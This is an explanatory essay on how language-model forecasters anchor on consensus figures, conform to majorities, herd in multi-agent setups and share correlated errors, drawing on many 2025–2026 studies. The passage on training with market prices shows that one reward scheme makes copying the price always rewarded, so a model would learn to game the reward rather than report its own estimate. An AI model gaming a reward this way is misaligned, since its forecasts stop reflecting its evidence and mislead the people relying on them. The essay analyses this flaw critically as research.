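Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, studied a real consensus instead of a single opinion. They used 45,964 reports that US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2001 to 2024, each covering one of the first three quarters of a financial year. They tested 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, five of them specialised in finance.

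In the part about profits, the models forecast a company's earnings per share for the next quarter. They read management's discussion of the business, a comparison of the company's finances with those of others that filed on the same day, and a summary of analysts' forecasts. They then answered in one of two ways:

- *Directly:* The model gave its own earnings forecast. The prompt told it to use the consensus as a starting point and depart from it when the filing justified doing so.
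- *As an adjustment:* The model stated how much to add to or subtract from the analysts' average, up to 3 in either direction. The prompt told it to stay close to zero unless the evidence was strong.

The experiment measures the effect of making the consensus the default answer, not the effect of showing it, because the models had seen the consensus in both groups of forecasts.

This change raised the share of the models' forecasts that fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%. It also significantly increased the models' average error, and they beat the best individual analyst 7.4 percentage points less often.

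The paper reports that error increased by 10.8 but does not state the unit. The unit can hardly be dollars per share, because the models could adjust the consensus by no more than 3. The consensus would then have to be at least 7.8 dollars further from the truth than the models' direct forecasts, which is implausible because even the strongest models beat the typical analyst only 40% to 43% of the time when forecasting directly. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

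Wang and colleagues see a trade-off in which forecasts become more like the analysts' but less accurate. But copying cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' forecasts fell outside the range of the analysts' forecasts in about 40% of cases, despite an instruction to keep adjustments small. A model that copied the analysts' average by making no adjustment would always have stayed within that range, since the average always lies inside it.

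The adjustments also differed greatly between models. When the models forecast directly, their average position among the analysts' forecasts ranged from the 37th percentile for the most pessimistic model to the 49th for the most optimistic. When they adjusted a number they were given, the range was from the 30th to the 75th. Starting from the same number made the models less alike, perhaps because some habitually adjusted upwards and others downwards.

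In a separate task, the models read the filings and predicted which shares would do best on the first day the market could react. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the filing made no measurable difference on average. Adding the comparison with other companies improved the predictions slightly but significantly, so the models could use some kinds of context better than others.

### Telling sensible deference from anchoring

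Suppose the pension fund analyst's model is given a market price of 70% and forecasts 68%. It may have good reason to rely on the market, or it may stay close to any number in its prompt. We can't tell which from one forecast. We can't tell from a good average score either, because real market prices are usually reliable, so a model that stayed close to any number it was given would also score well.

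A better test varies the quality of the number and measures whether the model's reliance on it changes. The first step is to measure that reliance. The experimenter asks the same question in separate conversations, changing only the price:

weight = (forecast at the high price − forecast at the low price) / (high price − low price)

If the model answers 44% when the price is 40%, and 76% when it is 80%, its answer moves 32 points for a 40-point change in price, so the weight is 32/40 = 0.8. A model that simply copies the price has a weight of 1, and one that ignores it has a weight of 0.

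The second step is to repeat this with different descriptions of where the number came from. The prompt might attribute it to a busy market that traded this morning, to a market with a handful of traders, or to a random number generator. If the model's own estimate is typically off by 20 points, and its errors are independent of the market's, the best weight is

20² / (20² + *e*²)

where *e* is the typical error of the number in the prompt. The table compares the best weights with two ways of failing the test.

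| Source of the number | Typical error | Sensible weight | Anchored model | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy market | 10 points | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Market with a handful of traders | 40 points | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Random number generator | No information | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

When the market is busy, the anchored model looks almost as sensible as the ideal forecaster. The difference appears only when the price is a poor guide, as it is with the handful of traders. In that market, a sensible model whose own estimate was 58% would answer about 54% at a price of 40% and 62% at a price of 80%, while the anchored model would still answer 45% and 73%.

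How much weight a model should give the market price depends partly on how good the model is, so the weight it does give cannot alone show whether it trusts the market too much in general. The institute's models on ForecastBench should have given the price a weight close to 1. A model that does excellent research should give it less, and *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that a cautious mixture of the price and a model's revision of it could beat the price alone. But any forecaster should give a random number less weight than the price from a busy market.

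Andries and colleagues used a similar idea with people, varying whether a signal helped to predict returns. In this section's experiments with language models, by contrast, ForecastBench adds or removes the price, Fin-Bias makes the rating false without changing how reliable it appears, and the study of company filings changes the form of the answer.

*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (2026) is a good example of the first step. It keeps a company's reported earnings the same and changes only the analysts' consensus, so that identical earnings beat expectations in one version and miss them in another. It varies recent share returns and the tone of the commentary separately. A higher consensus should make the language model's market forecast less favourable here, because the same earnings now fall short of expectations. A strong response to the consensus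 can therefore be correct, so an experimenter has to work out the right response before calling the model's response anchoring.

The test needs a few precautions:

- *Web search should be off*, or the model may find the real price and recognise that the one in its prompt is false.
- *The prices should be plausible.* A price of 80% for a Mars landing next month is itself a sign of an error, so a sensible model would give it little weight whatever its source.
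- *Each prompt should run many times*, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.
- *Some prompts should show a track record instead of a description.* A model may have learned to discount the word "random" without being able to judge quality. If the prompt instead lists 20 earlier forecasts from the same source and what happened each time, the model has to work out for itself how much the next one deserves to count.

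## Language models that see or vote with other models' answers

Developers often design AI systems to copy the majority. A program may ask a model the same question 25 times and report the most common answer, or show several models each other's forecasts before they produce a final number. Some developers also train a model to agree with the majority.

Any of these methods can turn one mistake into a unanimous one, but this is an information cascade only if participants choose in turn, see only each other's choices and stop using their own evidence. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, give the exact threshold for a choice between two options. Let *b* be the probability of the first option given all earlier choices, and *q* the accuracy of the next participant's private signal. She follows her signal as long as

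1 − *q* ≤ *b* ≤ *q*

If her signal is right 70% of the time, she ignores it once *b* rises above 70% or falls below 30%.

### Voting among repeated samples

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Majority voting exploits this by sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a system draws 25 independent samples, each of which is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least 13 samples are, which has a probability of

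Σ (25 choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 13 to 25

| Each sample is right | Majority of 25 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 85% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 15% | 2% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the two rows by splitting the error of a vote into two parts. The model's favourite answer is the one it would give most often over unlimited samples. A limited number of samples can produce a different majority by chance. The probability of this, *V*, is 15% for 25 samples here and 2% for 101. The vote is wrong with probability *V* if the favourite is right, and with probability 1 − *V* if the favourite is wrong. Drawing more samples makes *V* smaller, so the vote becomes more accurate when the favourite is right and less accurate when it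 is wrong.

A good average score can hide this. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time on half of a set of questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single answer is right 60% of the time on average. A vote of 25 answers is almost always right on the first half but right less than 2% of the time on the second, so voting lowers the average to about 51%.

On reasoning tests, a model's most common answer is often the right one. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) cites gains of up to 18 percentage points from voting among a model's samples, but warns that the samples all share the model's systematic mistakes.

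Forecasting results are less encouraging. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared a single chain of reasoning with repeated sampling, using GPT-5.4 mini. Sampling improved the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.197 on 250 Polymarket questions, but worsened it from 0.261 to 0.271 on 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark. Giving every question in a set the same forecast, equal to the percentage of that set's answers that were yes, would have beaten both methods, with scores of 0.178 on Polymarket and 0.229 on FutureX.

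Voting does not meet the conditions of a cascade, because the model generates each sample without access to the others, and all the samples rely on the same evidence. If all 25 samples agree, we learn that the model is consistent, which is much less than we would learn if 25 people had investigated separately and agreed.

### One private clue and up to three advisors

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) comes much closer to the classic cascade experiments. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between two options that were equally likely at the start. Each model received one private clue and the choices of one to three advisors, whom the prompt described as humans or AI systems. Each advisor was exactly as accurate as the clue:

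- *Medical:* The model diagnosed appendicitis or diverticulitis from one symptom, which was right 66.7% of the time.
- *Legal:* The model predicted acquittal or conviction from one feature of the case, which was right 55% of the time.
- *Investment:* The model classified a start-up as a venture capital or a conservative investment from one characteristic, which was right 70% of the time.

The models worked through 52 cases in each task three times. When the evidence favoured one option by a single signal, they chose that option between 85% and 94% of the time, and with stronger evidence they almost always chose it. Much of their conformity was therefore sensible, since two advisors who agree outweigh one clue of the same quality.

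When the clue and the advisors cancelled out exactly, either choice was reasonable. In these cases, the models sided with their own clue 61% of the time in the investment task, 54% in the medical task and 40% in the legal task, where the evidence was weakest. The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave each source in their stated confidence. A weight of 1 is correct, and the last column below converts the weights into probabilities.

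| Task | Accuracy of each signal | Weight on the clue | Weight on an advisor | One advisor alone would move the model from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% |

The researchers interpret the legal result as a shift from weighing evidence to something like yielding to social pressure, brought on by high uncertainty. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the models treated advisors as moderately reliable in every task and did not discount them enough when their accuracy was barely better than chance. The resulting overconfidence was small. When three signals agreed in the legal task, the models reported 68% confidence on average, when the correct figure was 65%. The experiment also used only one accuracy level for each subject, so the legal setting itself may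 have caused part of the difference. Whether the advisors were human or AI made no measurable difference.

Claude 3.7 also took part in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, where it valued the asset from its own signal and ignored the other traders. One likely reason for the difference is that the prompt here gave the advisors' accuracy, whereas the trading models had to work out what each trade revealed.

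No cascade could form in this experiment, because no other participant saw the model's choice. But the results suggest how one would start if the models in the legal task chose in turn. If the first model picked acquittal, a second model with a clue for conviction would face a tie, and at the observed rate it would copy the first 60% of the time. Two choices of acquittal would therefore raise the probability that acquittal is correct from 55% to only about 56%, while two independent clues would raise it to 60%. Since 56% is still higher than the 55% accuracy of the next clue, even a perfectly rational third model would ignore its own clue, starting a cascade based on little more evidence than a single clue.

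### Majorities that are wrong, and majorities that grow

A model that answers a question correctly on its own can also switch to a wrong answer when others give it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. In a comparable experiment from 1990, people did so 32% of the time.

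Conformity partly depended on things that had nothing to do with evidence. When the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and the other seven in "Group Green", conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2%, although the colours meant nothing. A single dissenter who gives the right answer greatly reduces conformity among people, but a dissenter from the same group as the majority made no difference among these models.

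The majority in that experiment was fixed in advance. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, let one form from the agents' own choices. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read the lyrics and recommended the songs it liked. Agents differed in age, taste and other traits, but all the agents in a group used the same model. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose independently. In another 16 groups of 720, agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Half of these groups also saw the most popular songs at the top of the list.

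Two random halves of the same population recommended nearly the same songs when they couldn't see the counts, but parallel groups that could see them often made different songs popular. By this measure, models without built-in reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab, while reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people when songs were listed by popularity.

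Chance early choices also had longer-lasting effects among the models than among people. With the ordered list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did, but the models showed no consistent improvement.

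These groups meet more of the conditions of a cascade than any other case here, since the agents act in turn and see only counts. But a song's popularity remained positively correlated with its independent appeal in every population, so the agents as a whole never stopped using their own judgment. The task also had no correct answer, so the agents could not settle on a wrong one. Part of the effect arose because each agent could read the lyrics of only four songs and could not recommend a song it had not read. The effect shrank when Hashemi and colleagues raised the limit to 12. The comparison with people is also rough, since people listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked.

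Some researchers use "information cascade" even more loosely, for anything that spreads from one participant to the next. In Baumann and Starnini's *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), it means a political post spreading among copies of Mistral 7B prompted to maximise engagement. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never shared it, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The agents had no private evidence to disregard.

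### Forecasters that read each other's work

Forecasting models usually exchange more than a yes or no. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament, read each other's probabilities and reasons, and then forecast again. They measured accuracy by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A lower log loss means a more accurate forecast.

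| Group | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| The same three models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, but groups of copies did not. The evidence is weak, because the only significant result would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after a correction for four tests. The experiment is also a poor test of whether models can pool what they know, because the extra information did not improve even their initial forecasts.

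Li and colleagues had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast the Polymarket questions using up to 20 documents per question. When all three read every document, one round of sharing their probabilities and arguments reduced their disagreement by about three quarters. Their errors became almost perfectly correlated, so averaging the three forecasts barely improved accuracy.

In a second arrangement, all three copies read the same half of the documents, and each read a different share of the rest. They exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not probabilities. The Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.182 for the first arrangement. On FutureX, it was 0.221, compared with 0.243. In one case, the copies that read identical documents all trusted the same misleading document and missed by about 68 points. When the documents were divided, one copy kept a different view, and its argument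 reduced the group's error to about 26 points.

Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the private documents, but another of their tests complicates this. They gave all three copies every document and let them exchange arguments without seeing each other's probabilities. This was enough to reach 0.165 on the Polymarket questions, though it made almost no difference on FutureX. The damage on the Polymarket questions therefore seems to have come from the copies seeing each other's probabilities, which looks like anchoring.

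Neither experiment produced a cascade. The models revised their forecasts at the same time instead of in turn, and a probability with reasons reveals far more than a choice between two options. The copies that read identical documents had no private evidence to disregard. They lost only the differences in how they had interpreted those documents, but averaging was useful because of those differences.

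### Drawing on the same documents

Models can become more alike without seeing each other's answers. Many systems use *retrieval*, which means they search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026), presented at a finance workshop of the ICLR conference, tested how much this matters for trading agents.

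The agents traded cryptocurrencies on historical data, minute by minute. They all saw the same market data, followed the same cautious risk limits and could not communicate. Song varied only the *overlap ratio*, the share of retrieved documents that the agents had in common. As this ratio rose from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose steadily from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined positions also became more volatile, while their average profit did not consistently improve.

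Agents can still disagree often at a correlation of 0.41, but the correlation has a large effect on their total position. Suppose 25 agents take positions that typically vary by one unit each. Their average position typically varies by 0.28 units if the correlation is 0.04, and by 0.66 units if it is 0.41. A risk manager who treated the agents as almost independent would underestimate the swings by more than half.

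Despite the paper's title, this is spurious herding by the definitions used here. The agents did not see each other's trades, so they could not learn from one another's choices or form a cascade. They traded at historical prices, which could not respond to them, so the experiment shows that their trades moved together but not that they would destabilise a real market. Forecasting bots' predictions could move together in the same way. For example, three of the strongest bots in Metaculus's spring tournament got their news from AskNews.

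### Training on the majority's answer

Voting leaves the model itself unchanged. A method called *test-time reinforcement learning* uses votes to retrain it on questions for which nobody has supplied the answers:

1. The model answers a question many times.
2. A program treats the most common final answer as correct.
3. Each response that reached this answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0.
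4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the rewarded responses become more likely.
5. The adjusted model answers again, and a new vote sets the next target.

Wang and colleagues study a variant that replaces the rewards with pairs of responses, one that agrees with the majority and one that does not. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the first than the second.

Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that answer wins the first vote. Suppose also that each update doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

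| | Samples with the wrong answer | Chance that the next vote of 25 picks the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 15% |
| After one update | 75% | 0.3% |
| After two updates | 86% | 0.001% |

A small lead soon becomes almost impossible to reverse. If the favourite is right, the same process makes the model more reliable, which is how this training can improve reasoning without an answer key. The result depends on how often the majority is right at the start. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found on several benchmarks that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as questions get harder. The method is therefore most likely to entrench errors on hard questions, where a better model is most needed.

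Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, object that a vote discards any correct answer that is in the minority. They also use the model's confidence and the similarity of its reasoning across samples to choose the training target, which can sometimes recover such an answer. Wang and colleagues make the training more cautious when the vote is close. Across six benchmarks and five models, their method equalled or beat the strongest existing one in 24 of 30 combinations. But it addresses only votes that are wrong by chance. A confidently wrong model produces a vote as lopsided as a reliable one, and agreement among the samples can't reveal the error because it rises whether the model is learning the right answer or the wrong one.

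As in a cascade, an early result shapes everything after it, but there are no private signals because all the answers come from one model with the same information. The damage can also be harder to undo. People in a cascade still have their own evidence, and one new public signal may be enough to make them use it again. After this training, the model itself is less likely to produce the right answer, so correcting it takes evidence from outside the model, such as a calculation by another program, rather than more votes.

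### Training on a crowd's forecast

Forecasting models can learn from outcomes, but single outcomes are noisy. Events that a model correctly puts at 60% will still fail to happen four times in ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewards based only on outcomes as sparse and highly variable. A market price is less noisy, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends rewarding models for matching prices as well as outcomes.

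The paper describes an earlier scheme that counted a forecast as correct if it matched the market price or was up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60%, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct when the event happened, and any forecast from 45% to 60% when it did not.

The market price is therefore correct whether or not the event happens, as long as the range includes its endpoints. Suppose the price is 60% and a model has good reason to believe the chance is 70%. If it says 70%, it earns the reward only when the event happens, but if it says 60%, it always earns the reward. A model that can see or guess the price does best by copying it, and training will push it to do so.

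Another proposal, which has a milder form of the same problem, is to keep the reward for accuracy and add a penalty for departing from the market price. With equal squared penalties for missing the outcome and missing the price, the best forecast is halfway between the true probability and the price. By Le's figures, political contracts on Kalshi that trade at 70 cents in their last week pay out about 83% of the time. A model trained this way would learn to forecast 76.5%, which keeps half of the market's error. The penalty makes sense when there are few outcomes to train on and prices are accurate, but more training data would not remove the error.

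Such training amounts to imitating the market. It is not a cascade, because the model learns from past prices rather than choosing in sequence after others. Under the milder scheme, the model's private evidence still influences its forecasts, but less than it should.

Models trained on outcomes can have an advantage when the market is uncertain, which they could lose by copying it. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small open model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward. Its overall score was about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 against 0.256), and its lead over the frontier models tested was largest on questions that the crowd had not decided. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the best system did no better than chance when it bet against confident markets. But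 when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. Rewarding the system for matching the market would have discouraged those bets.

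## Models that see no price and no other answers can still err together

Suppose the pension fund analyst turns off web search and asks three models from different companies about the Fed in separate conversations. They answer 68%, 70% and 72%. If each model had started at even odds and reached about 70% from separate evidence, the combined odds would be 343 to 27, a probability of about 93%. If all three had learned the same evidence in training, the combined forecast should still be about 70%.

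The models saw nobody else's choices, so their agreement cannot be a cascade or herding, only spurious herding.

A model with no price in its prompt may still have been trained on thousands of old prices and forecasts. If newspapers spent a year reporting that economists expected a cut, the model may repeat that view. This is a kind of second-hand imitation, but it is still not herding.

A developer can prevent a cascade by hiding the models' answers from each other, but this won't correct mistakes the models share because of their training. Those mistakes will tend to recur on every run, whereas a cascade might go the other way on a second run because it depends on which models happen to answer first.

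### Three models and 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors in three models that are now old. Each model forecast 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt contained the question and some background but no crowd forecast, and asked for a single number without reasoning.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
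| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 12 points too high |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 7 points too high |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 14 points too high |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | not reported |

Spiro defined a model's error on each question as its forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. The mean correlation was then 0.78.

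A correlation is easier to interpret as an *effective number* of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would gain as much from averaging. For *k* forecasters whose errors all have a correlation of *r* with each other, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. The paper gives about 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of models grows (1/0.77), so even a thousand such models would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

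### Why unrelated forecasts have correlated errors

The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors subtract the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose their numbers at random, without reading the questions. Their forecasts have a variance of 0.04, which means they typically lie 20 points from their average. Half of the events happen, so the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Then:

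- The variance of each forecaster's error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.
- The covariance of their errors is 0.25, because the outcome is all they share.
- The correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

These two forecasters have nothing in common, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than those of Spiro's models. Both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

Excellent forecasters would also look like copies of each other. If two people know the exact chance of every event and report it, their errors are identical on every question and have a correlation of 1, although neither person has made a mistake.

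Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the gap between their forecasts. Spiro's correlations, Brier scores and average errors together imply that any two of the models were typically 25 to 29 points apart (measured as a root mean square), which is a large gap if we treat them as a single forecaster.

The average errors are better evidence of a shared fault. Over 568 questions, chance could explain an average error of about three percentage points, and all three models overestimated the probability of a Yes by more than that. A lack of information could be part of the reason. If most of the events did not happen, a model that has little relevant information and stays near 50% will be too high on average.

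Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. The comparison is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way on similar questions, which seems unlikely. The variance of a probability forecast cannot exceed 0.25, so when half of the events happen, the errors of people who guess at random would have a correlation of at least 0.5. Only very accurate forecasters who made unrelated mistakes could get as low as 0.1 to 0.3. A proper comparison would use individual Metaculus users' forecasts on the same 568 questions.

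Forecasting models that people build by hand can also make very similar errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) examined models that research teams had submitted to a US forecasting hub for COVID-19. The errors of their case forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.60, and some pairs exceeded 0.95. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute this to shared data and similar methods, though the 0.60 also reflects surprises that nobody could have foreseen. The hub's combined forecast, which drew on 28 models, was only about 1% more accurate than the best single model.

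### Measuring shared mistakes without the shared outcome

A better test would compare the models separately on questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. Every question in a group has the same outcome, so the outcome cannot create a correlation, and random guessers would show a correlation of about zero.

Well-informed forecasters would still agree to some extent, because they give higher chances to likelier events. So the test also needs forecasts from people of similar accuracy who answered the same questions without conferring. If the models' forecasts were more strongly correlated than those people's, the difference would point to something the models share with each other but not with people.

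Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, removed the effect of the shared answer in a different task. They asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities that are hard to look up, like the classic question of how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The answers were fixed facts that did not depend on luck. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 is off by one.

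All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers toward about a million. A model that answered "a million" to everything would show the same pattern, so the models could be this similar without any shared knowledge. But after the researchers removed this trend, two models' average errors on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, which shows that the models do tend to make the same mistakes.

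The cause is less clear. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may mislead almost anyone. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, but the researchers flagged only 5.5% of the questions as suspicious, and removing them made little difference.

Repeated answers from one model were even more alike. About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors came from a mistake that all its answers to a question shared. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had missed by the same distances but in random directions, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared mistake almost unchanged.

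Multiple-choice tests also avoid the problem of the shared outcome, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

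Random choice is too low a baseline, because good test writers include tempting wrong answers, and even people who have never met would fall for the same ones. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models with the same basic architecture agreed about 8 points more often.

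### Training text, tuning and distillation

A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text (*pretraining*). It then learns from examples of requests and good answers (*instruction tuning*) and usually from ratings of which answers people prefer. Models could become similar at any of these stages.

The most obvious explanation for shared errors is overlapping training text, since developers all draw on the public internet. If that text contains a popular but mistaken forecast, several models may learn it. Spiro found that the models' average errors by topic resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only five topics.

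*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) provides more direct evidence that pretraining matters. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

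The grouping was loose, however. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also had biases in opposite directions on two of the measures, and those directions mostly stayed the same after the swap. To show that overlapping text makes models err together, researchers would have to vary the overlap, for example by removing old forecasts from one model's training text but not from another's.

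Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that tuning does not easily override a preference from pretraining. They tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 to write metaphors, and it strongly favoured certain images even though none of them appeared in the tuning examples. When they added one example that used an image the model already favoured, the model used that image in 48% to 92% of its answers. When they added one that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It adopted an implausible image only after they added five to seven copies of the same example.

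Similar tuning can also make models more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of tuning. They measured the difference in overall meaning between the two models' answers to the same open-ended questions:

- After instruction tuning: 0.252
- After preference training: 0.172
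- After further training on tasks with checkable answers: 0.164

Preference training therefore brought the two models noticeably closer. The Allen Institute for AI developed both, so their tuning was probably more alike than it would be for models from two rival companies. Fortier and colleagues studied the same two families and found that each model's answers were already very similar to one another after instruction tuning, before preference training. The two results are compatible because a model can start to repeat itself at one stage and become more like other models at a later one.

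The third possible source is *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers, which could pass on mistakes along with skills, even to a model with different pretraining. Some of the models that Itzhak and colleagues tested had undergone a mild form of it, tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Sharing this data did not outweigh differences in pretraining, though distillation on a much larger scale might have a stronger effect.

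Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. Agreement this close suggests a common origin, but it does not show whether that was distillation, shared data or something else.

Of the three explanations, pretraining and preference training have some experimental support, though mostly from small open models and tasks other than forecasting. The evidence for distillation is largely circumstantial.

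### How disagreement improves an average

If several models make the same mistake, averaging their forecasts will not remove it. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s shows exactly what averaging can do:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − mean squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose one forecaster gives a Fed cut a 50% chance and another gives it 90%, so their average is 70%. If the Fed cuts:

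- Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.13.
- Each is 0.20 from the average, so the disagreement is 0.04.
- The squared error of the average is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09.

If the Fed does not cut, the members' mean squared error is 0.53 and the average scores 0.49, so the gain is 0.04 again.

Disagreement is not worth seeking for its own sake. If both forecasters had said 70%, the average would have scored the same without any disagreement, because they would have been more accurate individually. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against reading the identity as a causal claim because one cannot change the disagreement while holding everything else constant.

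The identity makes Spiro's figures look more encouraging than the effective number seems to. The three models had a mean Brier score of 0.175. Because they disagreed, averaging their forecasts would have lowered the score by about 0.026, to about 0.150, which is better than the best single model's 0.161. An effective number of 1.2 correctly implies a reduction of about 15%, but much of the remaining error was due to chance, and no forecaster could have removed it.

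In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the AI forecasting company Mantic studied which models are worth combining. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions. All five received research from the same search process, and that research may sometimes have included a market price.

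They then scored every permitted way of averaging five forecasts. The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They also calculated how much the score would fall if they excluded a model and chose the best team from the others, on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100:

| Excluded model | Loss in points |
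|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so similar that either could replace the other. The builder of nostreambot also found that Grok's forecasts correlated only weakly with the rest, so Grok's difference probably isn't an accident of one test.

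The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, which favours models that happened to do well on those questions. They report no margins of error. They also allowed at most three forecasts per model, so the best team of five had to include more than one model. A fairer test would choose the team using one tournament and score it on the next.

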